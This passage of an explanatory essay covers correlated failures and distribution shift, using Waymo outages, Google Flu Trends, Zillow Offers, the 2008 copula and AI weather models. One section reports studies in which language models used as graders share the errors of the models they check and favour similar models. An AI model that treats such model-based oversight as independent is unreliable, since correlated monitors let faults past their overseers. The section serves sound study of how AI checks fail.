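Adding checks shrinks the second term towards zero but has no effect on the first. In the example, even with ten checks, 2% of faults would get past all of them.

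For two checks, the error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation ρ between the errors are enough to calculate the overlap, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one check misses 10% of faults and another misses 5%, both miss 0.5% of faults when their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and about 2.5% when the correlation is ρ = 0.3. The maximum is 5%, when the weaker check misses every fault that the stronger one misses.

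With three or more checks, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often the checks all fail together. Suppose that two faults in every 100 defeat all three checks, and each check misses three more on its own. Now suppose instead that no fault defeats all three, but each pair of checks shares two misses and each check misses one more on its own. In both cases, every check misses five faults in 100 and every pair misses two together, so the correlations are the same. But all three checks fail together on 2% of faults in the first case and never in the second. Chen proves the general result and concludes that analysts have to count joint failures directly.

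A common cause can also overwhelm the people who handle failures. In a second invented example, 800 driverless cars share a help desk. Each car sends a request every two hours on average, independently of the others, so the desk receives about 400 an hour. The standard deviation is √400 = 20, so a desk that can answer 500 an hour will rarely fall behind. When requests are independent, the hourly number is also proportionally steadier for larger fleets, typically varying by 5% for 800 cars and 16% for 80.

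Then one event multiplies every car's requests by five, to 2,000 an hour. If waiting cars stand still and send no more requests, the queue grows to 600 cars, at which point the other 200 send the 500 requests an hour that the desk can answer. Three quarters of the fleet is now stationary, and each stopped car waits 72 minutes. The desk had enough spare capacity for random variation, but not for a change that affected every car.

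### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Waymo (2026) gives the most detailed account, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission.

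Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published days after the blackout, that it had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

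Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 PM, Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose far above usual and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

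Over those eleven hours, the cars had 1,593 stoppages, which the regulator defines as two minutes or more during which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and people retrieved the remaining cars manually. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car.

Waymo objects to treating the 1,593 stops as a measure of its effect on traffic. Not all of them happened at dark signals, and congestion, other people's erratic driving or routine obstacles such as a crowded merge may have caused some. These are fair reasons not to blame every stop on the confirmation rule, but the outage also caused much of the congestion, so stops in traffic jams could share a cause with stops at signals. Estimating how many stops the outage caused would require a count from an ordinary Saturday, which Waymo did not provide in its answer.

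Waymo also says that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That is good evidence that a single car can usually handle a dark signal, but not that several hundred can at once with a limited number of agents. The timing suggests that the volume of requests was the main problem, since the cars had coped with dark signals for hours before requests surged. But night was also falling at about 5 PM, which may have made the intersections harder to read, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

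Before Waymo gave its explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that wireless communications had failed, that the cars' software had rejected the agents' suggestions, or that Waymo had no good system for ranking and assigning requests once they exceeded capacity. Waymo's account supports the explanation that requests exceeded capacity, but does not establish whether Waymo had too few agents or managed the queue badly. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each vehicle as independent.

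Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. In the invented example, keeping the increase in requests below 25% would prevent a lasting queue without extra staff. But Waymo tailored both fixes to power cuts. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, favour extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. The case for such requirements is strong, because a larger fleet can add to a jam even if each car is as reliable as before.

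### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

Waymo's cars again blocked streets in San Francisco after the Independence Day fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of them stuck in and around the Presidio. Some ran out of power and needed towing. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Many people nearby also reported losing mobile phone service, and Koopman pointed out that a car without communications cannot get help. He added that Waymo had only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once.

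Koopman's explanation resembles what happened in December, but it was an expert's comment, not the finding of an investigation. Congestion is better documented as a shared cause. Barmann (2026) reports in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that more people than expected had come to the city, many by car. Uber, a rival taxi service, wrote a letter blaming obstructions by Waymo cars. Both the crowds and the Waymo cars could have contributed, since cars that stop in a traffic jam lengthen it.

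In a letter to California's transportation secretary, Mayor Daniel Lurie connected the two incidents and attributed much of the disruption on 4 July to Waymo and to gaps in state oversight. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides, which should let emergency crews move the cars, had not worked as designed. If those reports are correct, the backup failed at the same time as the system it was meant to back up. Lurie asked for working overrides, more openness about major events, and proof that robotaxis can handle large incidents. A city supervisor separately proposed fining companies whose cars impede emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

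Since then, Waymo has also withdrawn its fleet ahead of an event that could make many cars fail together. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company paused all service in San Francisco on 23 November 2026 ahead of storms, after its cars had held up traffic during flooding the week before. A pause prevents the cars from failing together on the road, but it also takes every car away at once from people who depend on the service.

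### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers now often use one language model to check another, or ask several and take the most common answer. Both methods work best when the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On HELM (71 models), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On HuggingFace's leaderboard (349 models), the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

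Later studies have found similar overlap in more specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

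Some shared errors come from flaws in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions in one benchmark, and traces some of their agreement to flaws in the test. If the official answer is wrong, models that answer correctly will agree with each other and be marked wrong. This may partly explain why more accurate models share more errors, since flawed questions make up a larger share of what they get wrong.

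The way a test is run can also make failures dependent. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that one model tended to get right or wrong together. Ali detected no such groups when drawing each answer independently, but did when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Both are small common causes that a tester can remove.

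### Voting and grading

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for effective sample size, the panel was therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would have been expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent voters.

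In Kohli's study and the one on Colombian law, the majority vote was little better than the best single model, and usually worse.

| Test | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first set of sentence pairs | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second set of sentence pairs | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

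Comparing voting with the best single model is somewhat harsh, because nobody knows which model is best until someone has graded the answers. Kohli's judges averaged about 67.5% accuracy on the first set, so voting was still better than picking one of them at random. Kohli also chose many items on which people disagree, so a "wrong" answer is less clearly wrong than it would be in arithmetic.

Chen's measurements avoid that difficulty by using mathematics problems with checkable answers. All 67 models, which came from 21 providers and included the leading models of mid-2026, failed on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%). No method that selects one of the models' answers can be right on those problems. Each multiple-choice science question was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models, but when Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions. With dozens of models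 and four options, at least one model will often guess correctly, but that doesn't help a majority vote much. On the Colombian questions, at least one model was right 98.4% of the time, but the majority was right only 84.3% of the time.

Choosing more varied models helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares ensembles selected for diversity with equally capable ones. The diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, with reductions ranging from 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions. The largest reduction came on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which the diverse ensembles also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. Chen likewise found that three different models of similar quality beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. When the models differed in quality,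 the weaker ones tended to outvote the strongest.

Similar problems arise when one model grades another. A judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. In one example from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Across nine judges, models that resembled the judge received higher scores even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

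Gorbett and colleagues found that using a judge from a different model family did little to reduce shared errors. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the internal activity of 15 models, whether each model judged a claim to be true or false. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. About half of the shared errors would have occurred even if the models' errors had been independent, so a more accurate judge may help more than a less similar one.

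Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it gives only a lower bound on shared errors.

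### The Gaussian copula before 2008

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when models' errors are correlated, voting cannot reduce the error rate below a certain minimum, however many models vote. The proof uses a Gaussian copula, a formula that combines separate probabilities of failure into a joint one. Banks used the same formula to value bundles of mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

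Banks pooled thousands of loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted. Its safety therefore depended on how defaults cluster. In its simplest form, the copula, which the analyst David X. Li applied to credit in 2000, gives each loan i a hidden score:

Sᵢ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ

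Here U stands for the economy, which affects every loan, and εᵢ for the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A loan defaults if its score falls below a threshold set by its own probability of default.

In a hypothetical pool of very many loans, each loan has a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money if more than 20% default. Under the formula, the chance of a loss to that layer is about 1 in 270 when ρ = 0.1 and about 1 in 23 when ρ = 0.3. The average default rate is the same in both cases, so analysts cannot tell them apart from records of individual loans. Analysts also had little relevant evidence about ρ, because the United States had not had a severe nationwide fall in house prices since the 1930s. When prices fell across the country after 2006, defaults rose together, and many securities with the highest credit rating lost much of their value.

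In 2009 the journalist Felix Salmon, writing in *Wired*, called Li's equation the formula that killed Wall Street. Part of the criticism is that a Gaussian copula with ρ below 1 cannot represent a single event that makes every member of a pool fail, because the chance that all fail shrinks to zero as the pool grows. Chen found the same weakness in a Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of the 67 language models. It predicted that all would fail on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the actual 5.2%.

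But the inputs were at least as important as the formula. In the invented pool, keeping ρ at 0.1 but doubling each loan's chance of default to 10% raises the chance of a loss to about 1 in 16, a larger increase than tripling ρ causes. The same formula would have shown the danger if banks had used more pessimistic inputs. The official US inquiry's 2011 report on the crisis put most of the blame on failures of regulation and corporate governance and on excessive borrowing. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears, who interviewed people in the industry, found in 2014 that many of the banks' own modellers had distrusted the copula. They had kept using it because traders needed a common way to communicate prices, and because their banks had built it into risk controls and bonus calculations.

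## Stationarity

Banks that priced new mortgage bundles from old loan records were assuming stationarity. The condition has two exact forms.

Let Zₜ be whatever the process produces at time t, such as the inputs and label of one case. The process is strictly stationary if, for any times t₁, …, tₖ and any delay h,

(Zₜ₁, …, Zₜₖ) has the same joint distribution as (Zₜ₁₊ₕ, …, Zₜₖ₊ₕ)

A process Zₜ is strictly stationary if shifting all the observations in time by the same amount leaves every joint probability unchanged. Weak stationarity, which applies to numerical data, requires only that the mean and variance are finite and constant, and that the covariance between Zₜ and Zₜ₊ₕ depends only on the gap h. For example, a process might produce independent values, drawn from a standard normal distribution on even days and equally likely to be +1 or −1 on odd days. Its mean is always 0 and its variance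 always 1, so it is weakly stationary. It is not strictly stationary, because a value above 2 can occur only on even days.

A stationary process can still vary a great deal. It can produce a year of wet and dry spells if the chance of each kind of spell stays the same. Daily temperatures are not stationary, because July is warmer than January, but a forecaster can account for this by including the date as an input.

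### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it meets in use. There are two ways to split the joint probability of inputs X and label Y into factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | At the mango stall |
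|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, P(X) | The chance of each label for given inputs | The stall sells softer fruit, but a mango of a given colour and softness is as likely to be good as before. |
| Label shift | The mix of labels, P(Y) | The inputs typical of each label | A poor harvest leaves fewer good mangoes, but the good ones look the way they always did. |
| Concept drift | The chance of each label for given inputs | Possibly the mix of inputs | The supplier switches to a variety that stays green when ripe. |

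The types overlap, because a change in how common a label is usually also changes its probability for given inputs. Deciding which factor has stayed the same takes knowledge of the domain. For example, label shift is plausible for a disease because the disease causes its symptoms, so it can become rarer while patients who have it look the same as before. Unlabelled inputs are not enough to determine which factor has changed. If the new green mangoes have the same mix of colours and softness as the earlier mangoes, someone has to taste them to detect a difference.

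Any of these changes can be slow, as when a population ages, or sudden, as when a process jumps from one regime to another. A regime is a period with its own fairly stable distribution.

### One medical test at two clinics

Label shift can make a model's output much less reliable without changing its accuracy. Suppose a test detects 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people who don't (its specificity). At a specialist clinic, 20% of patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, the test correctly flags 180 of the 200 who are ill and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 who are well. Of the 260 positive results, 69% are correct.

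A general practice then adopts the test, but only 2% of its patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, the test correctly flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 who are well, so only about 16% of positive results are correct. The test is right for 90% of patients at both places, but a doctor who learned at the clinic to trust positive results will be wrong about most positive results at the practice.

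If only the prevalence has changed, the practice can estimate it without diagnosing anyone. With prevalence π, the share of positive tests is r = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so

π = (r − 0.1)/0.8

In the practice, 11.6% of patients test positive, and the formula gives the correct prevalence of 2%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the test's specificity is still 90%. If the patients have other illnesses that lower it to 88%, about 13.6% test positive and the formula gives a prevalence of about 4.5%, more than double the true value.

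### Reweighting old data

Under covariate shift, developers can reuse old examples by giving more weight to those that resemble the new cases. If p(x) is the density of inputs in the old data and q(x) the density in use, the risk in use is

R_Q(f) = E_P[ (q(X)/p(X)) · ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

where the expectation is over the old distribution P. Suppose 80% of the patients in a test set are under 60 but only 40% of future patients will be, and a model errs on 4% of younger patients and 12% of older ones. The test score is 5.6% error. Younger patients get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and older ones 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the weighted error is 8.8%, which is what the model will have in use.

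The formula requires the label to depend on the inputs in the same way as before, and it requires a good estimate of q(x)/p(x). A common way to estimate this ratio is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and convert its predicted probabilities into weights.

The third requirement is that the old data contain every kind of input that will occur in use. Even when they do, estimates are imprecise if a kind that is common in use is rare in the old data, because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². In the example, 1,000 test patients provide about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones. If only 1% of the test patients were over 60, each of those patients would need a weight of 60, and the 1,000 would provide about as much information as 28. With no older patients, calculating the weight would involve dividing by zero. The model would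 still make predictions for older patients, but they would depend on its inductive bias, and the old data could not be used to check them.

Reweighting is more dependable for estimating a model's error than for improving the model. Byrd and Lipton found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019) that the effect of reweighting on a neural network tends to fade as training continues. The weights matter less when a network can fit every example, because it can reduce its error on some examples without increasing it on others.

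### Retraining and the speed of change

Practitioners usually respond to a changing world by retraining on recent data, which works only if the world changes slowly relative to the time needed to collect and label new examples. Suppose a quantity rises by 0.5 points a month, and a forecaster estimates its current value by averaging the last w months. The average is w/2 months out of date, so it is too low by 0.25w points. If one month of data gives a standard error of 3 points, averaging w months reduces it to 3/√w.

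The typical total error is about 3.0 points with one month of data, nearly all from noise, and about 3.1 with twelve months, nearly all from outdated data. Four months is close to the best choice, with an error of about 1.8. If the quantity changes eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to about one month and the typical error doubles to 3.6.

Delayed labels cause an error that more data cannot reduce. If outcomes take three months to arrive and the quantity moves by 4 points a month, an average of past outcomes is at least 12 points behind. The forecaster can add an estimate of the trend, but the forecast overshoots when the trend slows.

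For four months after a jump, a four-month average still includes some data from before it. A shorter window drops the old data sooner, but it also drops the data from the last crisis, which may be the only evidence of what the next one will look like.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues explained the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They compared 50 million common searches with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that fitted best. On held-out data, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

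Within months of its launch, Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived in spring, outside the normal flu season. Google revised the model that autumn. In the winter of 2012–13, the revised model overestimated flu, with estimates at the peak roughly double the CDC's.

In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues analysed the failure. The estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, not only at the winter peak. They pointed to changes that Google had made to its search engine. In June 2011 it began suggesting related search terms, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could lead healthy or mildly ill people to make more of the searches that the model counted. The same number of searches would then correspond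 to fewer flu cases, which is concept drift.

Google mainly blamed heavy news coverage of the flu season, which would have had a similar effect. Lazer and colleagues had some evidence for their explanation, since searches about flu treatments and about telling flu from a cold tracked the errors closely, but outsiders could not test how the model would have performed that winter with the old search engine. They also raised a problem that does not involve change. With 50 million candidate searches and only 1,152 data points, some searches were bound to match the flu season by chance, and the developers had already needed to remove some about high-school basketball. Accidental matches would help explain the failure in spring 2009, but not the persistently high errors after mid-2011.

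Lazer and colleagues used a much simpler method, projecting the current flu level from CDC figures a few weeks old, and their average error was about a third smaller than that of Flu Trends. Combining the two sources cut the Flu Trends error by more than half, so the searches still contained useful information, but someone had to keep recalibrating them against the CDC figures. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

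### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses directly from their owners in 2018, to renovate and resell at a small profit. On the company's earnings call for the third quarter of 2021, the chief executive, Rich Barton, said the plan had depended on forecasting the price of a home three to six months ahead (Zillow Group, 2021). Zillow had tested whether it could do this using historical data and many simulations. Its target was to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on each home.

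In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made 5.76% per home. In the third quarter, it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). For the fourth quarter, it expected to lose between 5% and 7%. Zillow closed its home-buying business on 2 November and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff.

Zillow took a write-down of about $304 million, or about $31,000 for every home it bought in the third quarter (Zillow Group, 2021). It attributed the write-down to buying homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had already agreed to buy. Barton said, "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

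House prices rose by almost 20% in the year to August 2021, a record, and then continued to rise, but more slowly. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a filing in a lawsuit by its investors, explains how a slowdown could be so costly. When prices were rising fast, the company adjusted its offers upwards to avoid bidding too little. When growth slowed in the summer, the same adjustments pushed offers above the eventual resale prices. In a hypothetical example, a buyer who expects prices to rise by 1.5% a month for four months will overpay by about 4% if they rise by only 0.5% a month. That error is twice the margin Zillow allowed itself, and it applies to every house bought that month.

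One rival explanation is adverse selection. Owners know things about their homes that are missing from a pricing model's data, and they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Only about 10% of serious sellers accepted Zillow's offers. If the model's errors were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 4%, and the 10% of owners with the most generous offers accepted, Zillow would overpay by 7% on average even though its model was right on average. Real sellers also accept for convenience, so the true effect is smaller.

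But adverse selection does not easily explain the timing. Zillow also faced adverse selection in the second quarter, when it made an unusually large profit, and it could have learned from past resales to lower all its offers. Selection may have worsened as the market turned, if owners noticed the slowdown before the model's estimates reflected it. Checking this would require comparing the homes Zillow bought with those whose owners rejected its offers.

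Management decisions are a stronger rival explanation. On the earnings call, the finance chief, Allen Parker, said that the company had chosen to buy faster after a good first quarter, even though its forecasts were not keeping up with prices. The investors allege, according to a court's summary in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026), that Zillow was falling behind competitors and started "Project Ketchup", in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. The investors also say that Zillow cut what it paid contractors, many of whom then took on less work, leaving it with a backlog of unrenovated homes. A backlog makes forecasting harder because each home takes longer to sell.

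These are allegations, and a trial now looks unlikely. In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Later that month, the company agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the lawsuit, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

Competitors' results help to separate the explanations. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* shows that the median markup on homes resold by companies of this type fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter. Zillow's own sales contributed to the drop, but a change in the market probably affected all these companies. RealTrends (2021) reported that Opendoor, the largest, sold 5,988 homes that quarter and lost $57 million, but Opendoor stayed in business. Redfin's chief executive said the company had begun lowering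 its offers in March because it expected price growth to slow in the summer (RealTrends, 2021). Redfin sold only 388 homes in the quarter, but its caution suggests that the slowdown was foreseeable.

The company wrongly assumed that forecasting errors would stay within the range of its historical simulations. Errors in both quarters were bigger than it had thought possible, which is why the result swung from a large profit to a large loss. The decision to buy quickly while forecasts were lagging explains much of the size of the loss. If the investors are right about the 7% increases, managers were also overriding the model, so its forecasts were not solely to blame. Barton rejected the option of calling the pandemic and the boom freak events, adjusting the models and carrying on. He thought it naive to expect no more such disruptions, and the business would have needed to be many times larger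 to be reliably profitable.

### Regimes missing from the training data

Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies jumps of this kind with a model that has two regimes, calm and crisis. Each period, a calm world turns into a crisis with probability p₀₁. A share π of the training data comes from crises. If a model's risk is R₀ in calm periods and R₁ in crises, and the world is calm now, then for the next period

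R(future) − R(training mix) = (p₀₁ − π) · (R₁ − R₀)

The first factor measures how much the share of crises differs between the training data and the future, and the second measures how much worse the model does in a crisis. The gap is zero if either factor is zero. If 5% of the training data come from crises, the chance of a crisis next period is 20%, and the error rate is 10% in normal periods and 40% in crises, the risk is 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percentage points, higher than under the training mix.

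Poudel then proves that no learner can avoid some loss if its training data contain no crises. Imagine two possible worlds that are identical in calm periods. In a crisis, both produce a type of case that never occurs otherwise, but the correct label for it is "yes" in one world and "no" in the other. Calm data are the same in both worlds, so the learner can only guess, and in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time. If the new type makes up a share 2ρ of crisis cases, the extra error is at least

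p₀₁ · 2ρ · ½ = p₀₁ρ

With a 5% chance of crisis and 40% of crisis cases being new, the unavoidable loss is one percentage point, however many years of calm data the learner has. The argument resembles the no-free-lunch theorems and depends in the same way on treating both worlds as possible, so someone who knows what crises are like can do better. Once the training data include some crises, the unavoidable loss shrinks as the effective sample size grows.

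The paper also tests the theory on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices. Poudel trained five types of model on eight years of data at a time to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, and tested them on the following two years, for 84 such periods. A statistical procedure labelled each day calm or crisis, mainly according to volatility. The predicted penalty was the difference between the crisis share in training and in the test period, multiplied by a measure of how easily a classifier could tell calm days from crisis days. It had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.729 with the actual gap in risk.

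That figure is much less impressive than it looks. Poudel calculated the penalty using the actual crisis share from the test period, which nobody would have known in advance. By the identity above, the actual gap is the difference in crisis shares multiplied by the difference in risk. Both quantities therefore include the difference in crisis shares, and they would be correlated even if the theory added nothing. The measure of how distinguishable the regimes are contributed little because it barely varied, at 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

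When Poudel used only information from the training period, the correlation was 0.084, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.097 to 0.272. Poudel acknowledges this and presents the method as a way to diagnose failures afterwards, not to forecast them. But Poudel's claim that matching the training mix to the future is "empirically unreachable" is too strong. Poudel's forecast used the daily probability of moving from calm to crisis, which is a poor estimate of the share of crisis days over two years. Poudel did not test a better forecast, though one might still fail because eight years contain few regime changes.

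### The argument from non-ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a more sweeping claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that machine learning cannot work in some domains, even in principle. They base this claim on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one sufficiently long run equals the average over all possible runs. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the starting amount, while the median player has half a per cent of it left.

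They argue that machine learning needs training, testing and use to share one fixed distribution. In their view, human intelligence and its surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems, so the distribution in use will always differ from the one in training, and a low error in testing does not guarantee a low error in future use. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They accept that complex systems can be partly modelled, and that language models are effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output.

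Non-ergodicity does not imply a changing distribution, as the example of the shopper with a single crate shows. The share of good mangoes settles near 80% or 20%, never at the market's 50%, so the process is non-ergodic. It is also stationary, and after a dozen mangoes the shopper can predict the rest of the crate well. Wealth in the gamble is non-ergodic too, but the odds are the same in every round, so a learner can estimate them from past rounds and correctly predict that most players will lose. Poudel's two-regime process, by contrast, is ergodic, but a learner with only calm data can still fail in a crisis, because ergodicity concerns infinitely long runs and training data are finite.

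A model doesn't necessarily fail when the data distribution changes. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, and no event's probability differs by more than 3 percentage points between training and use, the expected loss can rise by at most 0.03. Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee without some limit on the difference. They are also right that theorems showing that a neural network can represent almost any continuous function don't help, because the theorems assume that a fixed function exists and don't ensure that training will find it.

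The remaining claim, that human affairs lack enough stable structure to learn from, is empirical, and non-ergodicity cannot establish it. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate simple counterexamples by saying that their own gamble does not generalise to real complex systems. A fairer test would be a real system that is complex by their standards.

### Hurricanes and record-breaking weather

The atmosphere seems to be non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith say that water in a bottle stops being ergodic when someone heats or shakes it, and the sun heats the atmosphere unevenly every day. The mix of weather is also not stationary, because no two hurricanes are the same and the climate is warming.

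Machine learning still forecasts hurricanes well. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

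The likely reason is that the physics does not change. Most AI weather models learn to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its present state, and repeat the step to produce longer forecasts. The present state varies endlessly, but the same laws determine what follows from it, so a warming climate is mostly covariate shift. House prices have no comparable laws, and Google could change what a search indicated by redesigning a page. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly point to this serious difference between weather and human affairs, but it means that a model's success depends on how stable the relationship between inputs and outcomes is, not on whether the process is ergodic.

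Even when the relationship between inputs and outputs is stable, a model can fail on inputs unlike those in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed all category 3 to 5 storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and then used it to forecast category 5 storms. It consistently predicted storms that were too weak. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could forecast category 5 storms there with some skill because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. The effect of a gap in the training data therefore depends partly on what the model can learn from other cases.

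AI weather models show a similar weakness on real record-breaking weather. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared several leading AI models with the European weather centre's conventional model, which calculates the weather from equations of physics. The AI models often beat conventional ones on ordinary days, but they made larger errors than the conventional model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated record heat, by a larger margin the further the temperature exceeded the old record. The conventional model has an advantage on such days because its equations hold at temperatures that no weather station has recorded. The AI models tested date from 2022 and 2023, so newer ones may do better.

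## Predictions that change what they predict

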